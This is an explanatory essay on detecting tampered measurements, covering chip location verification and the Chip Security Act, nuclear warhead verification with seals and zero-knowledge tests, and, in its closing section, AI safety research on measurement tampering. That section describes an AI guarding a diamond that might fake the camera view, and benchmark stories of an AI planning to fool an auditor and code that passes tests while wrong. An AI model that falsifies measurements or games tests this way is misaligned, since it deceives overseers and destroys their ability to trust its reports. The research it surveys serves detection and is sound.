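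The farmer doesn't have this problem, because an insurance policy pays the same amount whether the reading passes the threshold by five degrees or a tenth of a degree. On an afternoon when the air reaches 21.9°C, holding a hand near the sensor could warm it enough to trigger the payout. The farmer's reading would differ from those at neighbouring stations by no more than it does on many ordinary days.

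Statistics can sometimes reveal tampering without identifying any single incident. Dai and colleagues were able to compare thousands of five-minute periods before and after the contract existed, and again after its rules changed. An insurer with many policies could check whether readings just above 22°C are more common at insured stations than at uninsured ones nearby. An insurer with only one farmer and one payment a year would have far too few readings for such a test.

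## Location checks on AI chips

Since 2022 the US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but it has no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after it leaves the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has more devices to follow than its inspectors can visit. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

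One proposed remedy is to make the chips prove their location by distance bounding over the internet. The distance limits are hundreds of kilometres instead of a few metres.

### Timing a signed reply over the internet

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical proposal, describes how such a check could work:

1. The operators set up landmark servers at known places, mostly by renting them from cloud companies.
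2. The manufacturer gives each chip a signing key and a certificate.
3. The chip contacts one landmark, which passes its address to other landmarks near the place where the chip is supposed to be.
4. Each landmark sends the chip about 20 challenges and times the signed replies. It keeps only the shortest time, because that reply suffered least from congestion.
5. Each landmark turns its shortest time into a distance, and together the distances mark out a region that should contain the chip.

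Suppose the shortest round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and has to cover the distance twice, so the chip is at most

300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km

from the landmark. In ordinary glass fibre, light travels only about 200 km in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km.

That is precise enough for many export cases. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold controlled chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so no reply from there could arrive in less than 17 milliseconds, however good the cable. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen.

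A smuggler can easily add delay, for example by routing traffic through another country, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. According to AI Frontiers, a very slow response could be consistent with the chip being anywhere on Earth, which might itself prompt an investigation.

The time the chip takes to sign also loosens the limit on its distance. The landmark could subtract that time, but as with contactless cards, a smuggler who signed faster than expected could then make the chip appear closer than it is, by 150 km for each millisecond saved. Over these distances, it is often safer not to subtract the signing time.

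Satellite navigation would give a much more precise position, but its signals often can't get through data centre walls. A smuggler could also fake the signals or relay genuine ones from an antenna in the permitted country. *Location Verification for AI Chips* nevertheless suggests Galileo's signed signals as a supplement for sites near borders. Relaying is hardest to detect there because the antenna can be close to the chip, which keeps the extra delay short.

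### How routing limits precision

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Some providers send even domestic traffic through another country, which can make a nearby chip seem distant. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light, or 100 km at the speed of light in fibre. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so with one extra millisecond, a measurement from a landmark on the Taiwanese coast may no longer rule out that the chip is in mainland China.

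To get tighter limits, the landmarks can first measure the delays between one another. Because their positions are known, these measurements give a curve of the greatest distance normally seen for each delay. In the proposed method, about 95% of the measurements fall within the curve, so about one limit in 20 is too short even when no one cheats. If ten landmarks each set a limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The system therefore has to tolerate some wrong limits when it combines them.

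In research that the proposal cites, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error of less than 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the US with 450. A median gives little information about the largest errors, which matter most when a wrong estimate could lead to an accusation of smuggling. The proposal therefore recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

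The curve also assumes that smugglers use ordinary network routes. If it allows 600 km for a 10-millisecond reply because local cables are indirect, a smuggler with a straight private fibre could still reply in time from 1,000 km, and one with a chain of microwave towers from almost 1,500 km. Only the speed-of-light limit, 1,500 km in this example, holds whatever the smuggler builds. According to the proposal, such attacks would be expensive and likely to attract attention. They may still be worthwhile near a border, since AI Frontiers mentions a single smuggling operation, to Russia, that involved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million.

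### A demonstration and Nvidia's own software

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the delay-based method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The demonstration used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers, so a working system may not need its own servers. Transformer gives no accuracy figures. The demonstration is evidence that the parts work together, but weaker evidence that they would withstand smugglers.

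Nvidia has since gone further with Fleet Intelligence, software announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The software was optional until Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

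Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The 100,000 chips covered so far belong to customers who chose to run the software. A shell company that plans to disappear would not have volunteered, so experience with these customers is weak evidence of how the software performs against smugglers.

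### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on a legal requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips be "outfitted with" location verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from July of that year, extended the deadline to one year and let the department choose among four kinds of safeguard:

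- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-based company that it still controls all its chips
- timed checks by landmark servers
- other methods that the department accepts as verifying location "with significant confidence"

Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been the target of tampering. The draft states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or special location hardware.

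The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That version keeps the one-year deadline and the choice of methods (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Supporters then had the bill added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to publish the text within days.

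The Act was therefore not yet law in early December 2026, but it probably will be soon, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the final text keeps the committee's choice of methods, the Commerce Department could accept audits and company statements instead of timed replies.

### Back doors, privacy and cost

China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in mid-2025 over claims that its chips contain location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches or back doors. Critics in the US compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan to build a back door into encrypted communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that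 the new features would give attackers another way into the systems that use the chips.

Supporters reply that answering a timed challenge requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. This is true of the basic scheme, but some supporters also want ways to restrict chips' operation. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests slowing or disabling chips that fail their checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. A customer in Malaysia could reasonably worry that a system introduced to check its chips' location will later be used to disable them remotely.

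The privacy objection is weaker for the measurements themselves. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that they don't reveal what a customer does with a chip or exactly where it is. However, the July 2025 draft would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which is more sensitive than a single round-trip time.

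Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Transformer cites estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices in the Russian case, $12.5 million would buy about 330 chips. The US government's own costs also look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts them at $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

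The industry also doubts that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate, a demand that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls a Catch-22. Nvidia's 100,000 monitored chips weaken the industry's objection, but a trial in which testers try to cheat would answer it better.

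### A copied key or a dishonest landmark

Like any distance check, this scheme fails if someone copies the key. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur with the copied key could answer every challenge on time while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip itself and that extracting one takes highly specialized tools. The laboratory attacks on server processors recovered keys from ordinary memory, so they would not directly expose a key that never leaves the chip. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one. An extraction that costs $100,000 would not be worthwhile at roughly $37,500 per chip, the figure in the Russian case. A flaw in the chips' software that leaked keys would be far more damaging, because one discovery could defeat the location checks on thousands of chips.

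Most AI chips also can't communicate with a landmark directly. The server's main processor does it for them, and the smuggler controls that processor. If the AI chip proves its identity once and the processor then answers the timed challenges alone, the processor can be in Kuala Lumpur while the chip is in Shenzhen. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore requires that the processor only pass on messages the AI chip has signed. The processor then has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for a signed reply, which takes too long. The paper adds that newer designs help by placing the chip and the processor close together.

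The landmarks also have to report times accurately. A corrupt one in Singapore could report 5 milliseconds for a reply that took 30. If the operators expect at most two landmarks to be corrupt, they can require three to rule out China, since at least one of the three would then be reliable. This fails if all three run on one cloud company's computers and someone there changes the clocks. The proposal would protect landmarks with remote attestation, but attestation doesn't show where a server is, so the operators would have to rely on the provider's word or an inspection.

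Knowing exactly where a chip is may not be enough for the government, because a Chinese company can remotely use rented chips that never leave Malaysia and so pass every location check. The US has begun to address such rentals separately, with rules on remote access that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026.

### What a missed reply shows

The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. Some chips with honest owners also don't respond, because they are in storage, broken, behind a firewall or on a network kept offline for security. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, but a smuggler can file a false report.

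Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them abroad, where none respond to location checks. Of the other 99,000, 5%, or 4,950, don't respond for ordinary reasons. Only 1,000 of the 5,950 unresponsive chips, or 17%, have therefore left the country. That is far too few to justify penalizing every owner of an unresponsive chip, but it is useful to an inspector, who would find a chip missing in about one in six inspections instead of the one in 100 expected from choosing chips at random.

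Repeating the check helps only if the ordinary causes of missed checks are temporary. If each honest chip misses a check 5% of the time at random, only about 12 honest chips will miss three in a row, and almost 99% of the chips that do so will be smuggled. If the 4,950 honest chips that missed the first check are in storage or permanently offline, they will miss the later checks too, the smuggled share will stay at 17%, and someone will have to inspect the chips in person.

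Visits can fail too. Rehman objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give an owner time to prepare. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a recent case in which alleged smugglers set up dummy servers and moved labels. This could deceive an auditor who only counts machines and reads serial numbers. But a dummy can't sign a fresh challenge, and an inspector could plug a small timing device into each server and reject any reply that takes longer than a chip in the same room would need.

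## Measuring instruments in arms-control inspections

An inspector who points a radiation detector at a nuclear warhead may learn how to build one, whereas plugging a timing device into a server reveals little that the server's owner would want to hide. The gamma rays and neutrons a warhead emits depend on its materials and how they fit together, and all nuclear-armed countries keep those details secret.

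Past treaties largely avoided this problem. They concentrated on missiles and bombers and had no reliable way to verify that a country had dismantled a warhead, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. A treaty that covers the warheads themselves needs a way to show that the object in a closed container is a real warhead, because a country could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, is the prover, and the inspectors are the verifier.

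### An instrument that both sides must trust

The host needs to know that the instrument can't leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. The inspectors need to know that it reports what it measured and has no hidden switch that lets the host choose the result. Kütt and Glaser call the host's checks certification and the inspectors' checks authentication (*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, 2019). Each is fairly easy alone, but both sides want to be the last to examine the instrument. After the measurement, the inspectors may not be able to examine it at all, because it could still contain secret data.

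Since the late 1980s, engineers have worked on information barriers, which take a full measurement inside a closed system and show only whether the object passed, for instance with a green or red light. Inspectors therefore get very little information. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser warns that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

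Some barriers test for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host then knows exactly which fakes will pass. Other barriers compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A template is harder to imitate, but it is secret, so somebody has to guard it between inspections.

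Most of these systems were too complicated for either side to check thoroughly. American researchers developed one with five computers for a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser conclude that thirty years of work had produced no barrier that both a host and an inspector would accept.

### One device to use and one to take home

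If the inspectors can't open the device that measured the warhead, they can open an identical one. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose the following procedure:

1. Both sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines several copies until it is satisfied that they leak nothing.
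3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. In their own laboratory, the inspectors dismantle the copies they took and compare them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen device at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The device that measures the warhead never leaves the host's site, and the copies that leave have never been near a warhead.

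If the host has altered a fraction f of a large stock of devices and the inspectors examine k of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 5% and k = 60, the chance of detection is about 95%. The formula assumes that an examination always reveals an alteration. If it reveals one only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. If the alteration is a hardware Trojan that no available test can detect, the chance is zero however many devices the inspectors dismantle.

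Real inspections would probably involve a few expensive devices, and the host needs to alter only the one that the inspectors use. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a device and alters one. The inspectors use one copy and dismantle the other nine, so the host has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of being caught. A government that wants to keep the treaty would be foolish to accept those odds, though one that already plans to leave it might find them more acceptable.

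MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues write in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random choice "does not 'solve' the authentication problem". It lets inspectors check a copy of the device at home for as long as they need, but the device left behind must stay unchanged until the measurement. It may spend that time in a building the host controls, far from the border. Dividing the instrument into small modules makes copies easier to carry home, but the modules are also easier to lose track of.

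Testing the device on site is difficult too. Normally, inspectors would test it on a radioactive source that its designer knows nothing about. But a realistic source would be several kilograms of the host's own plutonium or uranium, and the host would probably know which source the device was measuring.

### How well seals work

To keep a device unchanged, the two sides can watch it continuously or seal it. A seal is supposed to show that somebody has opened a container, not to stop them from opening it. Defeating a seal means getting past it without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico reported defeating all 94 seals they studied with simple, cheap methods.

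Ten years later, Johnston, Warner and colleagues examined 244 seals in detail in a larger study, *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). One well-practised person working alone could defeat every seal. The fastest attack on each took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. Expensive seals were hardly better, as each extra dollar on the price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. The team had also defeated seals used in nuclear applications.

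These figures are two decades old, come from specialists who had practised each attack, and depend on how people inspected the seals. Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, mostly changes in how people install and check seals. An inspector who has handled many defeated seals and knows what to look for would therefore do much better than one who only checks that the seal is still there.

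An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair the seal or replace it with a counterfeit. Johnston and colleagues built seals that instead store evidence that nobody has broken in, and erase it when somebody does. One prototype, made with eight dollars' worth of parts, sits inside the container and holds a secret key. When a sensor detects that somebody has opened the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds and displays the time with a matching two-letter code. The inspector knows the code for each minute. An intruder can't restore the key and has one chance in 169 of guessing the code for the minute when the inspector opens the container. The seal also erases the key when its battery runs low, so an inspector can't reliably tell a dead battery from a break-in.

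### A detector with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics easier to trust. They built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor, which dates from the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed its complete circuit, so inspectors can compare a chip with that reconstruction. Such a slow and simple processor also leaves little room for hidden functions.

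Their other argument is that a chip designer in the 1970s could not have planned to corrupt an inspection system that nobody would design for another forty years. A genuinely old chip is therefore unlikely to contain a back door useful against this system.

The detector contains a crystal that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it. The computer sorts the flashes by energy and stops after 262,144 of them, which should take two to three minutes at a distance of one metre from a warhead. It then groups them into 12 energy bands and compares the result with the template:

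χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays in band i and Tᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 in a band and the detector counts 10,300, that band adds 9 to the total. Ordinary random variation adds about 1 per band. The object fails if χ² exceeds a threshold that both sides have agreed on.

Kütt and Glaser used a small source of radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. To make a fake, they added a little radioactive caesium to the same source. They measured each 150 times, and the χ² values of the two were clearly distinct.

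The argument from age applies only to the old parts. The researchers had to add two new circuit boards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to turn its pulses into numbers. A hidden switch on either board could falsify the result. A company still manufactures the 6502, so inspectors would also have to confirm that a particular chip is old. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip's circuit with the original under an X-ray microscope, or establishing the chip's age directly.

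### A warhead test that records no secrets

An inspection instrument doesn't need to protect secret information if it never records it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a warhead test based on this principle in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), and Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups and claims that both contain the same number of marbles, N, which she wants to keep secret. She also has two buckets and claims that each already contains 100 − N marbles. Bob decides which cup she must empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice is honest, he always finds 100 in each and learns nothing about N.

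Now suppose one cup contains 30 marbles and the other 20. Alice can prepare buckets with 70 and 80 marbles, but Bob has an even chance of pairing the cups with the wrong buckets, and then he finds 110 marbles in one bucket and 90 in the other.

In the warhead test, neutrons replace the marbles. The detectors are containers of clear gel with tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a sufficiently energetic neutron hits a droplet, the droplet turns into a visible bubble and stays that way, so the detector needs no electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the steps:

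1. The inspectors pick a reference warhead, for example from a missile in service. The host presents other objects that it claims are identical.
2. Both sides agree on N_max, the number of bubbles that the neutron beam would produce in a detector with nothing in the way.
3. The host privately prepares an array of detectors for each object. If a detector would record N_ref bubbles behind a genuine warhead, the host gives it N_max − N_ref bubbles in advance.
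4. The inspectors choose the angle and energy of the beam from those the host has prepared for. They then decide at random which array goes with which object.
5. The host exposes each object to the beam while both sides measure the beam's strength with their own equipment.
6. They count the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should contain about N_max.

The neutrons that pass through the object add N_item bubbles, so the total is

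(N_max − N_ref) + N_item,

which equals N_max if the object matches the reference. Real counts vary randomly around this value, and that variation could have leaked information too. But the sum of two independent counts of this kind varies in the same way as a single count with an average of N_max. The inspectors could have produced such numbers on a computer at home.

A host with a fake can prepare an array to match it but can't control where that array goes. Suppose there are n objects, including the reference, and one is a fake. The inspectors pair the fake with its own array with probability 1/n. If β is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the host escapes with a probability of at most

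1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

For n = 10 and β = 0.1, this probability is 19%, and three rounds with fresh arrays reduce it to about 0.7%. A host that presents nine fakes with nine matching arrays has the same odds as one that presents a single fake, because the outcome then depends on whether the reference warhead gets the only genuine array.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, for an N_max of 1,191. Results for the genuine arrangement scattered around N_max, as expected. The test clearly detected fakes in which they swapped the left and right sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The evidence was weaker when they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, since a genuine object would deviate that much about 1.3% of the time.

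Counting more bubbles would reduce the random variation, which is about 3% at 1,191 bubbles and half that at four times as many. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. In computer simulations for their 2012 paper, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

### Objections from Sandia

Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found a larger gap in the test, which shows that the objects are identical but not that they are warheads. If the reference is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues therefore conclude that the inspectors need a reference warhead they already trust, which must be present at every inspection and guarded in between. Taking one from a missile in service is a reasonable start, because a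 country that relies on its missiles has little reason to arm them with dummies.

The reviewers also worried that the host's secrets could leak. If an object stands slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the bubble counts. If the beam never starts, the detectors contain only the bubbles that the host prepared, which amount to a negative image of the warhead. For the same reason, the inspectors can't safely ask to see the system reject a fake. Marleau and colleagues suggest putting all the detectors in a box before counting, so that nobody can tell which position each one came from. They also expect that a single measurement could take hours, which would rule out the many repetitions that make cryptographic proofs reliable.

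They were most impressed that the inspectors choose late which array to use with which object, a step that could improve confidence in almost any instrument. The neutron-resonance experiment hides the warhead differently, by placing a filter of unknown composition in the beam with the object. The inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and composition of the filter and the object.

### What the mathematical proof assumes

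*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) presents a formal theory of such tests and identifies a small leak in an earlier version of the marble game. In that version, Alice puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets before adding those she wants to compare. If the random number is at most 999 and a bucket ends up with 1,050 marbles, Bob knows that Alice then added at least 51.

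To stop the leak, Alice prepares k sets of four buckets. In each set, two buckets hold r marbles each and two hold r + 1,000, where r is a random number from 0 to 999 chosen separately each time. Bob opens all but one set to check them. From the last set, Alice keeps only the pair that will bring the total to between 1,000 and 1,999, which makes every total in that range equally likely, however many marbles she adds. Bob decides which of the two buckets gets which marbles. If the two numbers she wants to compare differ, she goes undetected with a probability of at most 1/(2k), or one in 100 for k = 50.

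The proof treats each physical step as ideal. A sealed bucket, for example, is assumed to keep its contents secret unless somebody forces it open, in which case everyone notices. The claim that real equipment behaves this way is a trusted input. Philippe and colleagues also have to assume that the inspectors only count bubbles and never measure the faint radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors. The cryptography can't enforce that rule, so the host has to watch the inspectors.

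### Objects that nobody declared

All these methods test objects the host has chosen to present. They can also show that a particular container is harmless. In a protocol by Philippe and d'Errico, the inspectors bring bubble detectors that respond only to neutrons above a certain energy, and both sides check that the neutron source stays below it, so only fission in the container's contents can produce bubbles. The inspectors have recorded how each detector scatters laser light, so they would notice if the host had replaced one. The host can pick some of the detectors at random and take them apart, reversing the usual roles in random selection.

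However, no measurement of a container can rule out a second storeroom. If a country declares 1,000 warheads and hides another 50, every declared warhead can pass every test. The sampling formula doesn't help either, because inspectors can draw a random sample only from a list, and the hidden warheads aren't on it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A country can prove that it has something by showing it, but it can't show that it has nothing hidden. Searches can only make hiding less likely. Let p be the inspectors' estimate of the probability that a secret site exists, and s the chance that a search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the estimate falls to

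p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

If p is 20% and s is 50%, the new estimate is 11%. A country that knows where the inspectors will look can make s much smaller.

A refusal to allow searches is also hard to interpret, because a country with no hidden weapons can have other reasons to refuse. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him.

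### Agreements about AI

Governments that wanted to limit the training or use of AI systems would face the same problem. Each would want evidence of what its rivals' data centres were computing without revealing its own models or military work. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

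Their main proposal works as follows:

1. Equipment in the host's data centre computes cryptographic commitments to the code and data it processes. These commitments go to the other country.
2. The host sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments and test whether it complies with the agreement.
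4. Only the result leaves the building.

The neutral data centre is a much larger information barrier. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one among the research still needed.

AI chips could produce the commitments. Some already support confidential computing, the kind of protection that trusted execution environments offer. But laboratory attacks have extracted keys from server processors with such protection, so the proposal depends on both countries inspecting the hardware and then monitoring it continuously. Adding new safeguards to AI chips would take years. Chipmakers keep their designs secret, and nobody can check the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

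Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. Such a device doesn't need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could manufacture it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly. Like the 6502, its simpler hardware would be easier for both sides to understand. Harack and colleagues estimate that countries could design, build and install some of these devices in as little as several months, but they leave open how hard and expensive it would be to monitor whole networks. The countries would also have to make sure that no traffic takes an unmonitored cable. Using both sources of commitments would force a cheater to defeat two independent systems.

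Once the records are in the neutral data centre, the countries can check samples of them. Suppose a forbidden computation makes up one millionth of the recorded work. Sixty random checks would almost certainly miss it, and the countries would need about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding it. That many checks would be impossible with warheads, but computers can do much of this checking automatically.

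A secret data centre would send no records. To find one, Harack and colleagues rely on intelligence and on outward signs such as investment in chips and power supplies, which chip tracking could supplement. They assume pessimistically that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so a hidden project might not need one conspicuous building. Using the best consumer graphics cards, which are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, would make the project even harder to find. Armed forces may also refuse to say where their declared chips are, because an enemy could attack them. For this case, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and fit with monitoring equipment before the owner moves them to a secret location.

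## Experiments on detecting measurement tampering by AI

Insurers and arms inspectors worry about people who falsify measurements. An AI system could do the same if people judge its work by sensor readings or test results. Unlike a person's thoughts, an AI model's internal state consists of numbers that its developers can read in full. Researchers have therefore tested whether they can use these numbers to detect false measurements.

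### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It works as follows:

1. A model called the predictor receives the camera's latest images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
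3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well, then carries them out.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might lock a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond but leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the two videos look the same, the overseers can't tell which happened, so both sequences get the same score. The search may well settle on the faked picture if that plan is easier to find. More cameras would make faking harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that.

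The predictor, however, has to treat the two cases differently. To predict what the camera will show after the theft, it must account for the picture in front of the lens, so its internal state probably contains information about the picture. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and the problem of getting the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

### Two ways to answer correctly in training

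An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" works out from the internal state where the diamond is. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

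In the simple situations, people always give the true answer, so neither reporter makes mistakes and training doesn't favor either one. The reporters differ only when the video fools people, and nobody can supply correct answers for those cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other it has been stolen. The human simulator gives the same answer in both.

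Human error makes the problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples because the video was misleading, training favours the human simulator, which agrees with every label, over the direct translator, which disagrees with those 100.

This argument shows that training could produce the wrong reporter, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out how ordinary models behave.

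### The first benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing detection methods. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted set, in which they are sometimes all wrong at once. The researchers knew the truth about every example but withheld it from the detection methods.

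Each example in the diamond dataset is a short computer program that starts with a list called a vault, which contains an object called a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" then make changes. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code falsifies the shine and the description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still in the vault.

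The trusted set has 5,000 programs and the untrusted set has 20,000. In the untrusted set, 40% of programs pass all three checks with the diamond in place, and 10% pass them without it. Another 35% fail all three, and the remaining 15% pass some checks and fail others.

The second dataset contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. GPT-4 also decided what the auditor would find and whether the company really had the money, so the ground-truth labels depend on one model's output. The third dataset uses an elaborate text-editing puzzle. The fourth contains short functions, some of which pass every listed test but are wrong.

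The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table uses the same kind of score to show how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

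| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Prediction score | Methods that beat the simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness, description | 25,000 | 0.93 | Four |
| Stories | Bank website, phone call, transactions | 3,825 | 0.91 | Three |
| Text puzzle | Three properties of the edited text | 5,313 | 0.75 | Two |
| Functions | Five to ten tests | 113,560 | 0.80 | None |

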